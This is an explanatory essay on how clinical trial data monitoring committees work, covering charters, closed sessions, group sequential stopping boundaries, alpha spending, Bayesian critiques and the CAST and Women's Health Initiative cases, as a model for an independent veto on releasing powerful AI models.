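# Designing a final release veto for powerful AI from the experience of clinical trial monitoring

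## What a trial monitoring committee does, and what an AI release check would do

A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who examine a clinical trial's results while the trial is still running and tell the organisation behind it whether to continue, change something or stop. Some trials call it a data and safety monitoring board or simply a monitoring committee. Trials of treatments for deadly diseases have used these committees since the 1960s, so there is a long record of how they reach decisions and how they get them wrong. That record may be useful to a company deciding whether to release a highly capable AI model, because the company also has to decide with incomplete evidence, and the people who know the evidence best usually want to go ahead.

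### Why somebody has to look

In a randomised trial, researchers assign each participant by chance to one of two or more groups, called arms. One arm gets the new treatment, and the control arm gets the standard treatment or a placebo, an inactive lookalike. Because the arms differ at the start only by chance, researchers can attribute a large later difference in an outcome such as deaths to the treatment. They judge the treatment by an outcome chosen in advance, called the primary endpoint. The sponsor is the company or public body that pays for the trial and is responsible for it, and the investigators are the doctors who enrol and treat participants at each hospital.

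Researchers also blind the trial when they can, so that neither the participants nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. A patient who knew she was on the new drug might report feeling better because she expected to, and her doctor might look harder for signs of improvement.

Blinding can also hide harm. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance for sponsors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, gives the example of a diabetes drug trial in which some participants have heart attacks. People with diabetes have more heart attacks than other people anyway, so a single case reveals nothing about the drug, and the cases have to be counted by arm. If 30 people on the drug and 12 on the placebo have had a heart attack (invented numbers), there is reason to suspect the drug. A doctor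 at one hospital who saw two cases without knowing who took what could not have noticed the difference. Acute liver failure, by contrast, is unusual enough that one case can point to the drug, and the sponsor's own safety staff can pick it up. A count by arm is also needed to detect benefit, because if the drug is plainly saving lives, every further month of the trial leaves the control arm without it.

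Someone has to see the results split by arm, and FDA gives two main reasons why it shouldn't be the sponsor. The first is that results may leak. An investigator who hears of an early trend may recruit different patients or watch them differently, and FDA thinks even a facial expression can reveal a result. The second is that the sponsor may need to change the trial. Trials run for years, and in that time a rival drug may reach the market or a related trial may report results, giving the sponsor legitimate reasons to change the endpoint or stop recruiting some subgroup. If the sponsor has already seen the results by arm, nobody can determine afterwards how much they influenced the change. Sponsors avoid this problem by not seeing the results, which may be part of why companies accept the arrangement.

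### Where the committees came from, and which rules apply

A few trials had monitoring committees in the early 1960s. In 1967, an outside advisory group formalized the idea in a report to the National Heart Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on how to run trials spread over many hospitals. It became known as the Greenberg Report, after the group's chair, the biostatistician Bernard Greenberg. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) explains in an appendix that someone had to watch the accumulating data to keep participants safe, and that the people who designed and ran the trial could not be expected to judge that data objectively. Large government-funded heart trials took up the advice. An early one was the Coronary Drug Project, which tested cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack.

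Drug companies began using monitoring committees later, mostly from the 1990s. The FDA gives several reasons for the change, including that companies were running more trials with death or serious illness as the endpoint, and more trials jointly with government agencies, which often required a committee.

US regulations require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. For other trials, FDA only makes recommendations, and it states that "should" in its guidance means suggested, not required. The 2006 guidance still applies. FDA published a draft replacement in February 2024, but in July 2026 it still listed the draft as neither final nor in effect.

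The draft matters mainly as a sign of how far the use of monitoring committees has spread. In 2006 FDA told sponsors that most studies needed no committee. Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024), in *How to Run DMC?*, compared the 2006 text with the draft and found that FDA had removed most of its advice on when not to use one. FDA also notes in the draft that some committees now oversee a company's whole programme of trials for a product instead of a single trial.

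ICH E6(R3), the current international standard for the conduct of trials, was written by regulators and industry together, and it also lets the sponsor decide whether to set up a committee. Its newest part, an annex on trials that draw data from a wider range of sources, dates from June 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*. NIH, which pays for a great deal of American medical research, has had its own monitoring policy since 1998. On 2 November 2026 it proposed extending that policy from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, and it is taking comments until 6 January 2027. This would be a big extension, because almost two-thirds of the clinical studies NIH supports are not trials.

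For now, most monitoring committees exist because a sponsor wanted one or a funder insisted.

### One meeting, step by step

A committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician who knows how to analyse a trial partway through. A risky trial may add an ethicist. In 2006 FDA also suggested including someone who has the disease or whose close relative does. The draft drops this suggestion, and *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation asked FDA to put it back.

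Ideally, the committee's members meet before the first patient enrols, review the trial's plan, and agree a charter with the sponsor. The charter sets out who sits on the committee, how often it meets, who may see which data, how many members make a quorum, and how they arrive at a recommendation. It also contains or summarises the plan for interim analyses (scheduled looks at the data before the trial is complete) and the stopping boundaries (thresholds that the evidence must cross at one of those looks to justify stopping the trial). Everyone agrees to these rules before there are any results so that nobody can later suspect the members of changing them to fit the data.

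Some days before a meeting in the second year of a trial, an independent statistician sends the members a report. The committee has its own statistician, so this one is not a member and has no vote, and ideally works for neither the sponsor nor the team running the trial. The open part of the report covers the trial's progress for all participants combined, including how many have joined, how many have dropped out, and how late the hospitals are with their data. The closed part gives deaths, other outcomes and side effects for each arm. Statisticians often label the arms only as A and B, in case a copy is lost, and send the key separately. FDA wants the members to have that key because a trend that would worry them if the new drug were doing worse might call for no action if it were doing better.

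The meeting begins with an open session. Representatives of the sponsor attend, often with some investigators and members of the steering committee, which manages the trial, and occasionally with FDA staff. They go through the open part of the report. The sponsor can explain why a hospital has fallen behind or share outside news, such as the result of a related trial. Members of the monitoring committee can ask questions, but carefully, because the sponsor could infer something about the confidential results from a pointed question about strokes.

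After the visitors leave, only the members and the independent statistician stay for the closed session, where they go through the results by arm. FDA wants the members to see both harms and benefits so that they can weigh them against each other. Excess bleeding, for example, may be tolerable if the drug is preventing deaths but not if it has no benefit. The members can also ask for unplanned analyses. CTTI (2025), the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative, a public-private partnership that publishes advice on running trials, adds that they may request these analyses and call extra meetings without telling the sponsor. Some sponsors insist on having a representative in the closed session despite the risk, in which case FDA recommends that the members have the option of meeting alone in an executive session.

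The members then settle on a recommendation. The charter determines whether that takes a formal vote, but FDA expects sponsors to look for a chair who can bring the group towards consensus. A stopping boundary doesn't decide the matter for them. They usually recommend stopping when the results cross one, but they can decline, for instance because a new safety worry has made the balance of benefit and risk unclear. Their options are:

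- Continue as designed, which is the usual outcome.
- Continue with changes, such as a lower dose, stricter entry criteria if the harm falls mostly on one group of patients, or a new consent form that tells participants about a risk.
- Suspend enrolment or treatment until some uncertainty clears up.
- Stop because the treatment appears to do more harm than good.
- Stop because the evidence of benefit is already compelling.
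- Stop for futility, meaning that the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end.

A monitoring committee's options do not include redesigning the trial. Members who know the results can ask for changes on safety grounds, but only people who haven't seen the results can propose a new endpoint.

The committee's recommendation is very short. If all is well, FDA considers one sentence enough: "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." (DMC is FDA's abbreviation for the committee.) If the committee wants a change, it adds only the data the sponsor needs to make a sensible decision. CTTI recommends sending the message to a steering committee or to senior people at the sponsor who have the authority to act on it, not to the staff who run the trial day to day. The minutes of the closed session normally stay confidential until the trial is over.

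The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's advice, even when the advice is to stop the trial. If they disagree, CTTI wants them to try to settle it between themselves first. If they can't, the sponsor's decision stands, but the sponsor should send regulators and ethics boards the decision, its reasons, and the committee's written recommendation. Those bodies may then act on their own.

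### How it differs from an ethics board and a regulator

Two other bodies watch over trials, and it is easy to confuse them with a monitoring committee.

| | Ethics board | Monitoring committee | Drug regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main decision | Whether the trial may start | Whether to advise going on | Whether the product may go on sale |
| When | Before the trial, with reviews during it | During the trial | After the trial |
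| What it sees | The trial's plan, the consent form, blinded data | Results by arm as they accumulate | The complete results |
| Power | Can refuse approval | Can only recommend | Can refuse approval |

An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board) asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable given what the trial might achieve. A large trial can have many ethics boards, each responsible for its own hospital, but it has one monitoring committee. The regulator can halt a trial, but FDA staff generally stay blinded to interim results. In the 2006 guidance, FDA told sponsors that it would rarely if ever instruct them on whether to accept a committee's recommendation to stop.

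This arrangement is slightly odd because the people with the best view of the evidence during the trial have no binding power.

### The AI release check

A release check is the last go or no-go decision before an AI model becomes available outside the company that built it, whether as an app, a paid service or a file that anyone can download. By then, training and most testing are finished. The company's staff may already have been using the model in their work for some time, which is known as internal deployment and is not covered by a release check. Whoever makes the decision reviews evidence on what the model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work, then approves the release, attaches conditions, asks for more evidence or refuses. The decision can be wrong in two ways: a false go releases a model that should have been stopped, and a false stop holds back one that should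 have been released.

A release check can be advice, like a monitoring committee's recommendation, or a veto that the company cannot override. The proposal here is a veto, which is more power than monitoring committees normally have. It would also come at a different stage, closer to a regulator's decision on whether a drug can be sold than to anything in the middle of a trial. Monitoring committees are still worth studying because they let a few outsiders review confidential evidence that the sponsor would like to see, judge it against thresholds agreed beforehand, and give an answer in days or weeks.

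Some features of trial monitoring look easy to copy in a final veto on AI release, such as the charter written in advance, the independent analyst and the closed session. Others are harder to copy because they depend on the trial itself. A monitoring committee compares the number of deaths in two groups made similar by random assignment, and there may be nothing comparable to count before a model is released.

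## Statistical boundaries for stopping a trial early

When a monitoring committee compares deaths between the arms of a trial, one arm nearly always has fewer, and the members have to judge whether chance could explain the difference. They make this judgement several times during the trial. Each extra look increases the risk of mistaking a chance difference for a real effect, and stopping boundaries correct for that increase.

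### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians measure the gap between the arms with a z statistic, which is the observed difference divided by its standard error, the size of difference that chance alone typically produces. For deaths in a trial with two equal arms, z is roughly the difference in deaths divided by the square root of the total number of deaths. This works because, if the drug does nothing, each death is as likely to fall in one arm as in the other, like a coin toss, and after n tosses the typical lead of heads over tails is about √n. The same formula applies to heart attacks. In the invented diabetes trial, with 30 on the drug and 12 on the placebo, z is 18/√42, or about 2.8.

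If the drug does nothing, z will still be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of trials. Most trials use 1.96 as their cut-off for statistical significance, so they accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference that isn't there (a false positive, or type I error). This test is two-sided because it counts differences in both directions. The chance of declaring a useless drug beneficial is half of the 5%, or 2.5%.

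The 5% chance of a false positive applies to a single test. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how the chance of at least one false positive grows when researchers repeat the same test on accumulating data. It is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. It then rises more slowly, and a table in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives 25% for 20 tests and 37% for 100.

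If each look used new patients, two looks would raise the false positive rate further, to 9.75%. The increase is smaller than that because the second look includes all the data from the first, so the two z values tend to agree. It is still large because z fluctuates as deaths accumulate, even when the drug does nothing, and a committee that stops at the first significant result stops when z is high by chance. If the trial had continued, z would often have fallen back. Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, point out that in the idealised mathematics, someone who watched the data continuously from the start would be certain to see z cross any constant threshold, however high, even if the drug did nothing.

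One remedy is to apply a stricter test at each look at the data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that with ten looks, a significance cut-off of 1.07% at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. He also insisted that researchers write the number and timing of the looks into the trial's protocol beforehand.

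### Three rules for five looks

Stuart Pocock built a standard design on this idea in *Group sequential methods in the design and analysis of clinical trials* (1977). He thought it unethical to fix a trial's size and ignore the results until the end, but testing the data continually was often impractical. The compromise, called a group sequential design, was to divide the patients into equal groups and test the data after each group. Pocock's threshold for stopping is the same at every test. With five tests and an overall two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is z = 2.41.

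In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a threshold that falls with each look. For five looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, or 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k.

The third rule came from John Haybittle and, a few years later, Richard Peto and colleagues. It sets the boundary for z at 3 for every look except the last, which uses the ordinary 1.96. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the interim boundary as 3.5, but 3 is more common.

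The rules are easier to compare in deaths than in z values. The example here is an invented trial that ends after 360 deaths, with an analysis after every 72. The figures in brackets are the smallest difference in deaths between the arms that reaches the threshold.

| Look | Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | 2.41 (22) | 4.56 (40) | 3 (26) |
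| 2 | 144 | 2.41 (30) | 3.23 (40) | 3 (36) |
| 3 | 216 | 2.41 (36) | 2.63 (40) | 3 (46) |
| 4 | 288 | 2.41 (42) | 2.28 (40) | 3 (52) |
| 5 | 360 | 2.41 (46) | 2.04 (40) | 1.96 (38) |

O'Brien and Fleming's z-value thresholds in effect require the same difference in deaths between the arms at every analysis. If that difference is 40, stopping after 360 deaths would require 200 in the control arm and 160 in the treatment arm, which a good drug might achieve. Stopping after the first 72 deaths would require 56 and 16, which almost no drug could achieve. DeMets and Lan think this strictness is right early on, because there are few deaths to go on, the first patients to join may not resemble later ones, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the arms. But if the drug does save lives, the control arm goes without it for longer.

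Pocock's rule gives the best chance of stopping at the first or second look, but it makes the final test stricter. A trial that runs its full course and finishes with a z of 2.2 fails under this rule, although the same result would have been significant with no early looks, which is awkward to explain to doctors. The rule also requires a bigger trial. To keep a 90% chance of detecting a real effect with five looks, the sponsor has to plan for about a fifth more deaths than in a single-look trial, compared with about 3% more under O'Brien-Fleming.

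Haybittle and Peto's rule needs no special calculation. Each interim look adds at most 0.27 percentage points to the error rate, so the total stays close to 5% and the final analysis can use the conventional significance test. Late in the trial, however, the rule can make the committee continue when the outcome is hardly in doubt. For example, a drug group with 50 fewer deaths than the control group at the fourth look has not reached the threshold. If the remaining deaths split evenly, the difference will still be 50 at the end, well over the 38 needed.

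Suppose that at the second look there have been 87 deaths in the control arm and 57 in the drug arm. Dividing the difference, 30, by the square root of the 144 total deaths, 12, gives a z of 2.5. That is enough to stop the trial under Pocock's rule, but the trial continues under O'Brien-Fleming, which requires 3.23, and under Haybittle-Peto, which requires 3.

If the drug works about as well as it seems to, the next 72 deaths might split 43 to 29. The lead would then be 44, and a committee could stop at the third look under O'Brien-Fleming, though the result would fall just short under Haybittle-Peto. Between the two looks, 14 more patients would have died in the control arm than in the drug arm, and an earlier stop might have prevented some of those deaths. If the drug does nothing, later deaths will split about evenly, the lead will stay near 30, and z will shrink to about 1.6 by the end.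 In that case, stopping at the second look would have put an ineffective drug into use. The members can't tell from 144 deaths which case is true, so they and the sponsor decide which mistake they would rather risk when they choose a boundary before the trial.

### Spending the error rate

All three rules were designed for a fixed number of looks, and Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's also assume equal spacing. These requirements proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 heart attack survivors. Its organisers adopted the O'Brien-Fleming boundary from an unpublished copy of the paper, and the committee planned seven looks. At the fifth, z was just below the threshold. At the sixth, z was 2.82, above the threshold of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early.

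DeMets and Lan report that critics later faulted the statistics. The boundary assumed equal numbers of deaths between looks, but the committee had scheduled its meetings by the calendar. The boundary also had no threshold for extra meetings, if the members had wanted one between the fifth and sixth looks or a month after the sixth. Simulations suggested that uneven spacing usually had little effect on the O'Brien-Fleming error rate, but extra looks needed a new method.

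Lan and DeMets's solution was for the committee to fix in advance how much of the permitted error rate, α, can be used by each stage of the trial. The stage is the information fraction, t, which is the share of the planned evidence collected so far. In the invented trial, t is the number of deaths so far divided by 360. A spending function α(t) gives the total that can be used by stage t, rising from 0 at the start to α at the end.

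The O'Brien-Fleming version of the function comes from a short argument:

1. Multiply z by √t and call the result B. In the invented trial, B is just the running lead in deaths divided by √360. If the drug does nothing, B behaves like Brownian motion, a continuous random walk that starts at zero and has variance t.
2. Draw a horizontal line at height c. This is the O'Brien-Fleming idea of requiring the same lead throughout.
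3. Find the chance that B has touched the line by stage t. After touching it, B is equally likely to be above or below the line at t. So the chance of having touched it is twice the chance of being above it at t, which is 2 − 2Φ(c/√t). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
4. Choose c so that the total at t = 1 is exactly α.

The result is

α₁(t) = 2 − 2Φ(c/√t), where c is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2.

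This α is the one-sided chance of wrongly declaring a benefit. For the usual two-sided 5% test, statisticians set α to 0.025, which makes c about 2.24, and add a mirror-image boundary in the other direction.

The Pocock version, with the same one-sided convention, is

α₂(t) = α ln(1 + (e − 1)t).

Lan and DeMets could not derive this formula from a continuous boundary in the same way, because a constant z threshold is certain to be crossed. They chose it because it is simple and gives thresholds close to Pocock's.

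To turn either function into thresholds, the statistician starts at the first look, t₁, and finds the value that z would exceed with probability α(t₁) if the drug did nothing. At each later look, the threshold is the value that makes the chance of crossing for the first time at that look equal to the newly released part of the budget, α(tᵢ) − α(tᵢ₋₁). The later thresholds need numerical integration, because successive z values are correlated, but software does this routinely. For five equally spaced looks and α = 0.025 the results are:

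| Information fraction | O'Brien-Fleming type: spent so far | Threshold | Pocock type: spent so far | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.00005% | 4.90 | 0.74% | 2.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.04% | 3.35 | 1.31% | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.38% | 2.68 | 1.77% | 2.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.22% | 2.29 | 2.16% | 2.40 |
| 1.0 | 2.50% | 2.03 | 2.50% | 2.39 |

Halfway through a trial, a committee has used 62% of its allowed false-positive probability under the Pocock-type spending function and about 6% under the O'Brien-Fleming type. Lan and DeMets also tried α(t) = αt, which uses this probability at a constant rate and gives thresholds between the other two, falling from 2.58 to 2.28.

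The calculation for each look uses only the looks so far and the error probability they used, so nobody has to know how many more looks there will be. Suppose the committee in the invented trial is using the O'Brien-Fleming type, sees a z of 2.5 after 144 deaths, and doesn't want to wait for 216. It can meet at 180 deaths, when t is 0.5. The function allows an additional 0.11% chance of error between t = 0.4 and t = 0.5, which gives a threshold of about 3. The threshold at 216 deaths then rises slightly from 2.68 to keep the overall error rate the same.

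The members still need a decent estimate of the total number of deaths, since t depends on it. They also have to choose the function before they see any data.

A committee could abuse this freedom by scheduling extra looks when the results are near the boundary. DeMets and Lan found that the effect on the overall error rate was very small for both types of function, even when a strong trend led the committee to more than double the frequency of its looks. Michael Proschan and colleagues looked for the worst case and found that deliberately exploiting a spending function could double the error rate. With the commonly used functions, though, even the most exploitative choice of dates raised the error rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident. So a committee can schedule looks in response to the results, provided nobody chooses the function itself to suit the data.

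Lan and DeMets thought the O'Brien-Fleming type could be too strict at the very start, and suggested capping the threshold at 3.5. In their example, which has a one-sided false-positive rate of 5%, the cap lowers the first threshold from 4.23 to 3.50 and raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91. The other three don't change, because the early looks use very little of the false-positive budget even with the cap.

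### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think the number of analyses planned for a trial should not affect what anyone believes about the drug. Suppose two trials of the same drug each have 87 deaths in the control arm and 57 in the drug arm. In one, the researchers planned a single analysis after 144 deaths, and they report a significant benefit. In the other, they planned five analyses with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary, and they have to continue the trial. The patients and deaths are the same, and the trials differ only in what the researchers intended to do next.

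In Bayesian analysis, the number of times a committee looks at the data doesn't change the strength of the evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how well the drug works, and updates it according to how probable the observed deaths would be under each possible effect. The stopping rule depends only on data the committee has already seen, so it multiplies all of those probabilities by the same factor and cancels out. With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, 87 deaths without the drug and 57 with it give a 99.4% probability that the drug reduces deaths, whether this is the only look at the data or the second of five.

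Frequentists, who judge a method by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions, begin their reply with that flat prior. Someone who uses it and stops whenever the probability of benefit or of harm passes 97.5% will stop whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction, which is the naive rule again. If the drug does nothing, five looks will produce a false positive 14% of the time. For a frequentist, the number of looks matters because the error rate is a property of the whole procedure, and a regulator that judges many drugs has to care how often its procedure goes wrong.

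A Bayesian can answer that a flat prior doesn't describe anyone's beliefs well, since most new drugs don't have large effects. A sceptical prior might treat the drug as if it had already been through 144 deaths, split evenly between the two arms. The probability of benefit after the real 144 deaths is then 96%, and a committee waiting for 97.5% would continue. In the invented trial, this prior leads to z thresholds of 3.39, 2.77, 2.53, 2.40 and 2.32, so the boundary falls without any adjustment for the number of looks. Frequent looking is also less dangerous for a Bayesian who gives some prior probability to the drug having no effect. If the drug truly has no effect, the chance that the data will ever multiply the odds against "no effect" by 20 is at most one in 20, even with unlimited looks.

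The disagreement is therefore about whether to trust the prior. If it matches the actual mix of good and useless drugs, the Bayesian probabilities will be right on average whenever the committee stops. But the sponsor usually proposes the prior, and the probabilities won't be right on average if the prior is too optimistic. The frequentist guarantee covers only the case where the drug does nothing, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the drug. This seems a good reason to prefer it when one side has a lot of money at stake. It is also easier for an outsider to check how many times the committee looked at the data and which boundary applied than to check a prior.

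Regulators mostly favor frequentist methods but leave some room for Bayesian ones. In June 2025, ICH, the international body that sets trial standards, endorsed a draft guideline on trials that change their design according to interim results. FDA published it in the United States as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) and still listed it as a draft in May 2026. A footnote to its section on Bayesian methods describes the text as "not fully harmonized" and requests comments on when such methods are acceptable. The draft accepts Bayesian calculations that guide interim decisions in a trial whose final test keeps to a fixed false positive rate. It is more cautious when the conclusion itself rests on a prior built from outside data. The sponsor then has to justify the prior, simulate how often the trial would reach the wrong conclusion if the prior and the new data conflicted, and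 show the results from the new data alone.

### Why a boundary is a guide

Crossing a boundary only makes chance an unlikely explanation for the lead on the primary endpoint, so the committee remains free to let the trial continue. FDA said in its 2006 guidance that it expects sponsors to tell their committees to use their own judgement in such cases. FDA doesn't repeat that passage in its 2024 draft. There it describes the committee as "guided by" its plan, and asks for the stopping criteria to be in the trial's statistical analysis plan as well as the charter. It also asks committees and sponsors to consider, before stopping for benefit, whether they have enough data on safety, on how long the benefit lasts and on important groups of patients.

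If the committee continues a trial after the results cross a boundary, it does not raise the false positive rate, because the design already allows for that crossing. If it stops for benefit before the results reach the boundary, it adds a chance of a false positive that the design did not allow for. The 2006 guidance warns that the trial then no longer controls its false positive rate and that its results may be hard to interpret. A boundary for benefit therefore works better as the minimum evidence for stopping than as an automatic trigger. Committees usually act on weaker evidence when the concern is harm.

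FDA's E20 draft generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid when a committee departs from the planned rule after weighing benefits against risks. If a method is valid only when the rule is followed strictly, the protocol should state this. The draft also limits how early a committee should look for benefit. A trial that stops early tends to exaggerate the benefit, and it yields less information about safety because it has fewer patients and shorter follow-up. Safety information is especially important for vaccines, which go to healthy people, and for drugs that people take for years for conditions that aren't life-threatening. For these products, even a very large z after a few months may not justify stopping.

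Data also keep arriving after the decision to stop. Hospitals report some events late, and the trial's staff need time to check them, so the final count includes patients who weren't in the interim analysis. The E20 draft asks sponsors to report both the interim and final results. If the estimated benefit changes noticeably between them, sponsors have to look for an explanation.

At the sixth look, the beta-blocker trial's z-value was well past the threshold, but the committee still debated at length and asked for further calculations before stopping. The members were fairly sure that propranolol worked for three years after a heart attack. But doctors would also need to know whether to prescribe it for five years or longer, and the trial would never answer that question if it stopped. The committee decided that it had to release the results. DeMets and Lan describe the boundary as a useful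 guide in that decision, though not the only factor.

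## Stopping for harm and stopping for futility

The beta-blocker committee stopped its trial because the drug worked. Committees also stop trials because a drug seems to be hurting people or because a trial has little chance left of showing a benefit, and they require different amounts of evidence for each reason. A committee that wrongly stops for benefit puts an ineffective drug into use. One that wrongly stops for harm may keep a good drug from patients, but it also spares participants a risk that looked real at the time. Wrongly stopping for futility also keeps a good drug from patients, and is usually harder to justify because waiting for more data would have put fewer people in danger.

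### Whether harm needs less proof

Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, think it is probably prudent for a committee to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Doctors have a duty not to harm their patients, and money for trials is limited, so it should go to the treatments most likely to help. The case is strongest when the participants are healthy, since they have less to gain from the risk.

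Another reason is that a stop for benefit has to persuade regulators and doctors, who will act on it only if the evidence is good. An unlicensed drug can be kept off the market without proof that it is dangerous, so once benefit has become implausible and harm looks likely, continuing the trial could cause more deaths only to provide certainty that no one needs. This reasoning is much weaker when doctors already prescribe the drug, because stopping the trial on thin evidence may not change what they prescribe.

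The main objection is that early signs of harm, like early signs of benefit, are often due to chance and, as Tyson and colleagues point out, tend to shrink if the trial continues. If a trial of a good drug is stopped because of such a sign, every future patient who would have taken the drug loses out. Committees also look at many possible harms. In a trial of a harmless drug, a committee that compares 20 unrelated side effects and worries whenever z passes 1.96 in the direction of harm has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

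Trials differ in how much evidence of harm they require before stopping. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* requires less evidence for harm than for benefit, but also warns the committee about signals that come and go. *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, in stroke patients, suggests a threshold of three standard errors in either direction. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)*, a trial of defibrillation methods, requires a one-sided p-value below 0.0005 for harm, or a z of about 3.3. Requiring that much evidence before protecting patients seems hard to justify unless committee members feel free to act sooner.

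### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors often have extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who do are about four times as likely to die. In the 1980s doctors began giving them encainide and flecainide, two licensed drugs that suppress these beats very effectively. Most doctors assumed the drugs saved lives, although no trial had shown it.

To find out, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of NIH, funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, against placebo. Investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs openly, and randomised only those whose irregular beats fell by at least 80%. They planned to enrol 4,400 patients, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden death.

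The original design tested only for benefit, at a one-sided 5% level. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (DeMets and Friedman, 2006) describes how the monitoring board changed this at its first meeting, in March 1987, before enrollment began. The board tightened the test to 2.5% because members thought the evidence needed for benefit shouldn't depend on whether a test was called one-sided or two-sided. This cut the power to about 85%. The board also added a symmetric boundary for harm, which members didn't expect to need. They called it advisory because they wanted to be free to stop before the results reached it or to continue afterwards.

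The board first saw results in September 1988, when 1,147 patients had joined. The members had chosen to stay partly blinded, so the report called the arms Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients on X and 19 among 571 on Y. Either the drugs were preventing most sudden deaths or they were causing them. But 22 deaths were only about 5% of the number expected by the end of the trial, which was meant to test long-term use. The board made no recommendation, didn't ask which arm was which, and planned to meet again in six months.

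Group Y was taking the drugs. By the rough formula, z was already about 3.4 in the direction of harm, and DeMets and Friedman note that the result would have crossed the advisory boundary. They also note that hospitals had not yet reported some of the deaths. With those included, the count was 22 on the drugs and 10 on placebo, a z of about 2.1, which would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial in September, its evidence would have weakened as those reports came in, and cardiologists were already inclined to disbelieve it.

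The coordinating centre, which kept the data, checked the totals every month. In late January 1989 it warned NHLBI that the gap was growing, and on 2 March the board held a conference call and learned which arm was which. The board still didn't stop the trial, but asked the centre to verify the treatment codes, in case someone had swapped the arms, and to search every hospital for unreported deaths.

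The results held up. When the board met in April, the three drugs combined had crossed the boundary for harm. Most of the deaths were among patients assigned to encainide, flecainide or their placebos:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden cardiac deaths | 33 | 9 |
| All deaths | 56 | 22 |

The board recommended dropping both drugs when only about 15% of the expected sudden deaths had been recorded. It told NHLBI that day, and the investigators heard the next day. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden also heard immediately, because the trial had clinics there. The public heard soon afterwards, because many patients outside the trial were taking the same drugs. The final count was 63 deaths or cardiac arrests among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

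Stopping CAST in September would have been the right decision and would have saved some lives inside the trial, but the members couldn't have known that from the reported deaths. A retraction or a long argument over the unreported deaths might then have kept doctors prescribing the drugs for longer. So CAST doesn't show that a trial should stop at the first sign of harm. The delay is easier to defend than the blinding, because if the members had known in September that Y was the drug group, they could have ordered the search for unreported deaths five months earlier.

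CAST also showed that a drug can improve a measurement that predicts death while increasing deaths. The pilot study had established that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and had found no major toxicity. Everyone took a drug in the opening phase, before randomisation, so there was no placebo group and nobody could tell whether the drugs were causing deaths during that phase.

### The Women's Health Initiative

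NHLBI also sponsored the Women's Health Initiative, which tested hormone therapy in healthy women after menopause. Earlier studies had found less heart disease among women who chose to take hormones, and many doctors expected the trial to confirm this finding. Investigators assigned 16,608 women, aged 50 to 79, to estrogen plus progestin or placebo and planned to follow them for about 8.5 years. Heart disease was the primary endpoint, and breast cancer was the main harm they expected.

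Hormones could plausibly prevent some diseases and cause others, which made it hard to decide when to stop the trials. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how statisticians gave the monitoring board invented sets of results and asked each member whether to stop, continue or leave the matter undecided. The board used the answers to write its rules. Asking people to judge invented results seems a good way to find out what they mean by "unacceptable harm" before they have a stake in the answer.

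The rules had two stages. First, the result for a single disease had to cross an O'Brien-Fleming boundary. Because the participants were healthy volunteers, the board set a two-sided error rate of 10% for harm and 5% for benefit. For every harm except breast cancer, it then divided the 10% by seven to account for the number of diseases it was watching. At the tenth look, the thresholds were 2.68 for a heart benefit, −2.32 for breast cancer and −3.25 for any other harm. So the lower standard of proof applied only to breast cancer, the harm everyone had expected. An unexpected harm, including an increase in heart disease, needed more evidence than a benefit did.

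The second stage was a global index, which counted the first of these events to happen to each woman: heart disease, stroke, a blood clot in the lung, breast, endometrial or colorectal cancer, a hip fracture, or death from another cause. To stop for harm, the board also wanted the index to have a z below −1. This is a lax threshold (a harmless drug has a 16% chance of passing it at any one look), but its only purpose was to confirm that the drug's benefits elsewhere didn't outweigh the harm. Before the trial could stop for benefit, the index had to cross its own boundary.

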